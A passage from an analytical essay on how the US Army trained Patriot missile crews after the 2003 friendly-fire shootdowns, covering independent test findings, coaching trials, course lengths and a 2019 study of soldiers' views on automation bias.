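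The Army was slow to carry out two other recommendations that bear on the 2003 shootdowns. Since its report for 2005, DOT&E had recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, which would have come closer to the crowded sky over Iraq. By 2007 it was also asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the type of weapon that Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. Both recommendations were still open in 2017. The flight test was meant to check the Army's computer models, and without it testers had less reason to trust simulations of that threat.

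In its report for 2018, DOT&E found that PDB-8's combat performance was as good as PDB-7's or better, but noted "long-standing shortfalls in reliability and training". It also found new problems in how the equipment and its operators worked together, and its only recommendation that year was to fix those new problems.

These findings are good evidence that the Army did not solve its training problem in the fifteen years after the shootdowns, because DOT&E is independent of the Army and reached much the same conclusion after tests of four releases. They do not establish that crews still trusted the computer too much. "Complex engagements" could mean deciding whether a missile symbol is really an aircraft or, equally, coping with several kinds of missile at once. Hawley was more specific in 2017, when he wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests, particularly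 when events departed from the script and crews met something they had not trained for. If so, adding the 2003 incidents to the scenarios had taught crews to handle those incidents more than surprises.

### A trial of deliberate practice

Hawley's team had a chance to show the Army the kind of training the team wanted instead. With the air defence school, the team set up a trial course for an operational unit, built around deliberate practice under expert coaches. Hawley (2007), *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery*, describes the trial. The unit, 5-52 Air Defense Artillery, was the battalion that had shot down the F/A-18 four years earlier, although many of the soldiers had probably moved on by then.

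The team provided stand-alone simulators, prototype lessons, and experienced soldiers as instructors. It aimed the course at the middle stage of training, where it considered Patriot's built-in software particularly unsuitable.

The trial was meant to show what such training would look like, how well it would work, and how soldiers would receive it. Hawley reported positive results on all three, but his article gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. The course's designers also evaluated it. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that an ordinary unit could run this kind of training and that soldiers would accept it, but much weaker evidence that the training would reduce mistaken shots. Hawley called the trial a tentative first step.

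Afterwards the air defence branch became much more interested in stand-alone simulators, and units could acquire them. The branch did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Hawley points out that, in decades of military research, how instruction is designed has often mattered more than the equipment or the realism of the simulator. Without a coach, a new simulator may only give crews another place to rehearse their drills.

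Hawley blames old habits and the Army's preoccupation with technology. The proposed coaching was also harder to provide than the simulators, because a unit can buy a simulator once but must keep finding expert coaches and giving them time with each crew. The Army's personnel system made that difficult. Hawley's team found constant turnover in Patriot units, caused partly by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan but also by routine reassignments.

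### How crews trained in the mid-2010s

Researchers from the Army Research Institute and the contractor Northrop Grumman examined Patriot training about a decade after the shootdowns. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes interviews with 25 trainers and leaders at the air defence school and 30 more in operational units.

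Their figures support Hawley's view that courses had barely grown. The course for enlisted operators lasted 20 weeks, compared with 19 in the 2006 study. The basic course for new officers still lasted roughly four months (about 18.5 weeks), and only a fraction of it covered Patriot because most of them went on to other kinds of unit. Warrant officers, the branch's technical specialists, took a 35-week course, and the Army chose them from sergeants who already knew the system well.

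The job of protecting friendly aircraft nevertheless usually went to the people with the least Patriot schooling. A lieutenant or a warrant officer may serve as tactical control officer, but every one that Graves and colleagues observed was a lieutenant. The control assistant should normally be a sergeant, but the researchers saw more junior soldiers in the role, and in one unit a private regularly filled it.

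Lieutenants and junior soldiers therefore had to learn most of the job in their units, where the quality of teaching varied. Batteries had no official post for a trainer, so commanders assigned the work as an extra duty, and many trainers received little or no preparation. Some commanders carefully chose a knowledgeable lieutenant or sergeant, and some trainers had passed the demanding ten-week Master Gunner course. In one battery the trainer was a specialist, a rank below sergeant, who had a talent for teaching. Trainers often relied on their own experience or whatever materials they could find. This training fell far short of the expert coaching that Hawley's team had recommended.

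Training before a deployment was much better. A team of experts from the command in charge of Patriot put each battalion through three or four simulated air battles a day for up to two weeks. The battles lasted 20 to 45 minutes and used the geography, likely threats and rules of engagement of the unit's destination. Some included faulty equipment or broken communications. The experts introduced plausible but unexpected events and could change a scenario while it was running. After each battle, they reviewed the crews' performance and adjusted later battles to work on whatever had gone wrong.

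This comes close to the "unbriefed surprises" that the Defense Science Board asked for, and it is the best public evidence that the Army took the criticism of its drills seriously. The standard for a ready unit also appears to have risen. In 2003, air defence staff complained that units concentrated on the intermediate certification, Table VIII. By the mid-2010s, a battery's two main crews were also supposed to qualify at the most advanced level, Table XII.

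The improvement was limited because two weeks of good coaching just before a deployment cannot replace years of it, and the battles prepared crews mainly for an intense enemy attack. Graves and colleagues do not report how often friendly aircraft appeared as missiles in these battles. In ordinary certification, crews still often repeated a drill until they got it right. The researchers thought this helped crews remember and apply procedures, but they concluded that most air defenders gained technical knowledge of their system at the expense of decision-making.

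To help fill this gap, the researchers wrote a set of computer lessons for new control officers and assistants. The lessons give trainees an imaginary mission to defend friendly forces in the south-eastern United States and ask them to make the kinds of decisions that experts had described. They use no secret information and do not imitate Patriot's controls. Soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried the lessons and rated their own understanding and skills before and after. Their ratings rose in all eleven areas, but five of the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

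People who have just finished a course they enjoyed tend to think they have learned something, so this is weak evidence that the soldiers would make better decisions in a Patriot control van. But the lessons cost little, and a unit could use them without waiting for time on a simulator. An instructor could also stage a wrong classification on an ordinary computer, which would fit what the laboratory experiments imply about failures.

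### What soldiers worried about

If crews still trusted the computer too much, one might expect soldiers to mention it. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier received eight cards naming problems that can arise when people supervise an automated system, and ranked the problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, from 1 (least concern) to 8 (greatest concern). The results exclude three of the soldiers.

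| Problem | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 8 | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information into a picture of the situation | 6 | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 6 | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 5 | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4 | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 4 | 3.8 |
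| Automation bias | 2 | 3.0 |
| Doing two jobs at once | 2 | 2.8 |

Most soldiers knew what automation bias was and ranked it low. They said the Army stressed its severe consequences throughout their training, so they would not just go along with the system when deciding whether to fire. Two inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns had criticized the way crews learned to trust the system, so the Army had at least changed what it told its soldiers.

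Whether it had changed what they would do is less certain, since Skitka's students had followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew to be fallible. People are also poor judges of their own bias, because crew members who accept a wrong classification without checking it will usually think they judged it correctly.

The soldiers' greatest worry may be a cause of automation bias. Drzymala and colleagues found that bias can result from lack of knowledge as well as from carelessness. For example, an operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt what the screen shows. Soldiers said that they might learn which settings to change after a certain message without learning what the change did to the system. They gained much of their deeper knowledge by studying on their own, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment.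 They needed a good deal of training beyond certification to learn what the system's behaviour meant in bad conditions.

The 2003 shootdowns seem to fit misunderstanding of the system better than blind faith in it. One crew misread a missing IFF reply, and in the other case the tactical director apparently did not realise what readying a launcher would do in automatic mode. Some of the soldiers in 2019 dismissed confusion about modes because their training covered it, while others ranked it higher because it could lead to fratricide.

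Most soldiers also thought they could identify tracks reliably if they followed procedure, because several people and systems contribute to each identification. They expected trouble when a crew lost its main communications, had too much to do at once, or knew too little about how different objects fly. The isolated battery that hit the Tornado was in a position similar to that of a crew without its main communications.

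Warrant officers worried more about automation bias than the other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better are more aware of how it can mislead them. Another possible reason is that most of the warrant officers in the study trained or evaluated other crews, and so had seen many mistakes. Under either explanation, they were better placed to notice the problem, so their concern counts for more than the low average. The most experienced soldiers said that operators could still rely on the system too much in ways other than the decision to fire, for instance by memorising procedures without understanding them. They also said that operators might become less alert and rely on the automation more during long shifts.

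The sample was too small to test such differences statistically. Soldiers also disagreed more about automation bias than about any other problem, which the averages don't show. Its most common score was 1, but at least one soldier gave it 8. Because the soldiers had to rank the cards against each other, a low score means only that they thought other problems were worse. The researchers also watched nine training sessions and reviews, but they did not publish that analysis with the interviews, so readers cannot compare what soldiers said with how crews treated a doubtful track.

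### Training for an integrated system

Drzymala and colleagues had in mind the Army's next step, an integrated air and missile defence system that would connect Patriot with other radars and missiles, so that crews would supervise a network instead of a single battery. In principle this would help with a weakness that contributed to both shootdowns, because crews could compare data from their own radar with information from other sources. But it would also give crews more equipment to understand, and their main concern was that they didn't understand the equipment they already had.

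The researchers recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, not only which settings to change. They wanted crews to learn early how their decisions fit into the wider chain of command, and to practise each other's jobs before they deployed. They also proposed that evaluators score the thinking behind a decision as well as its result. A crew that held fire on a friendly aircraft for a bad reason would then fail the exercise.

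All of this evidence concerns crews who had trained by 2019. The Army may since have changed its courses, its simulators or how long it keeps soldiers in the job, so the evidence is a poor guide to how well prepared crews are in 2026.
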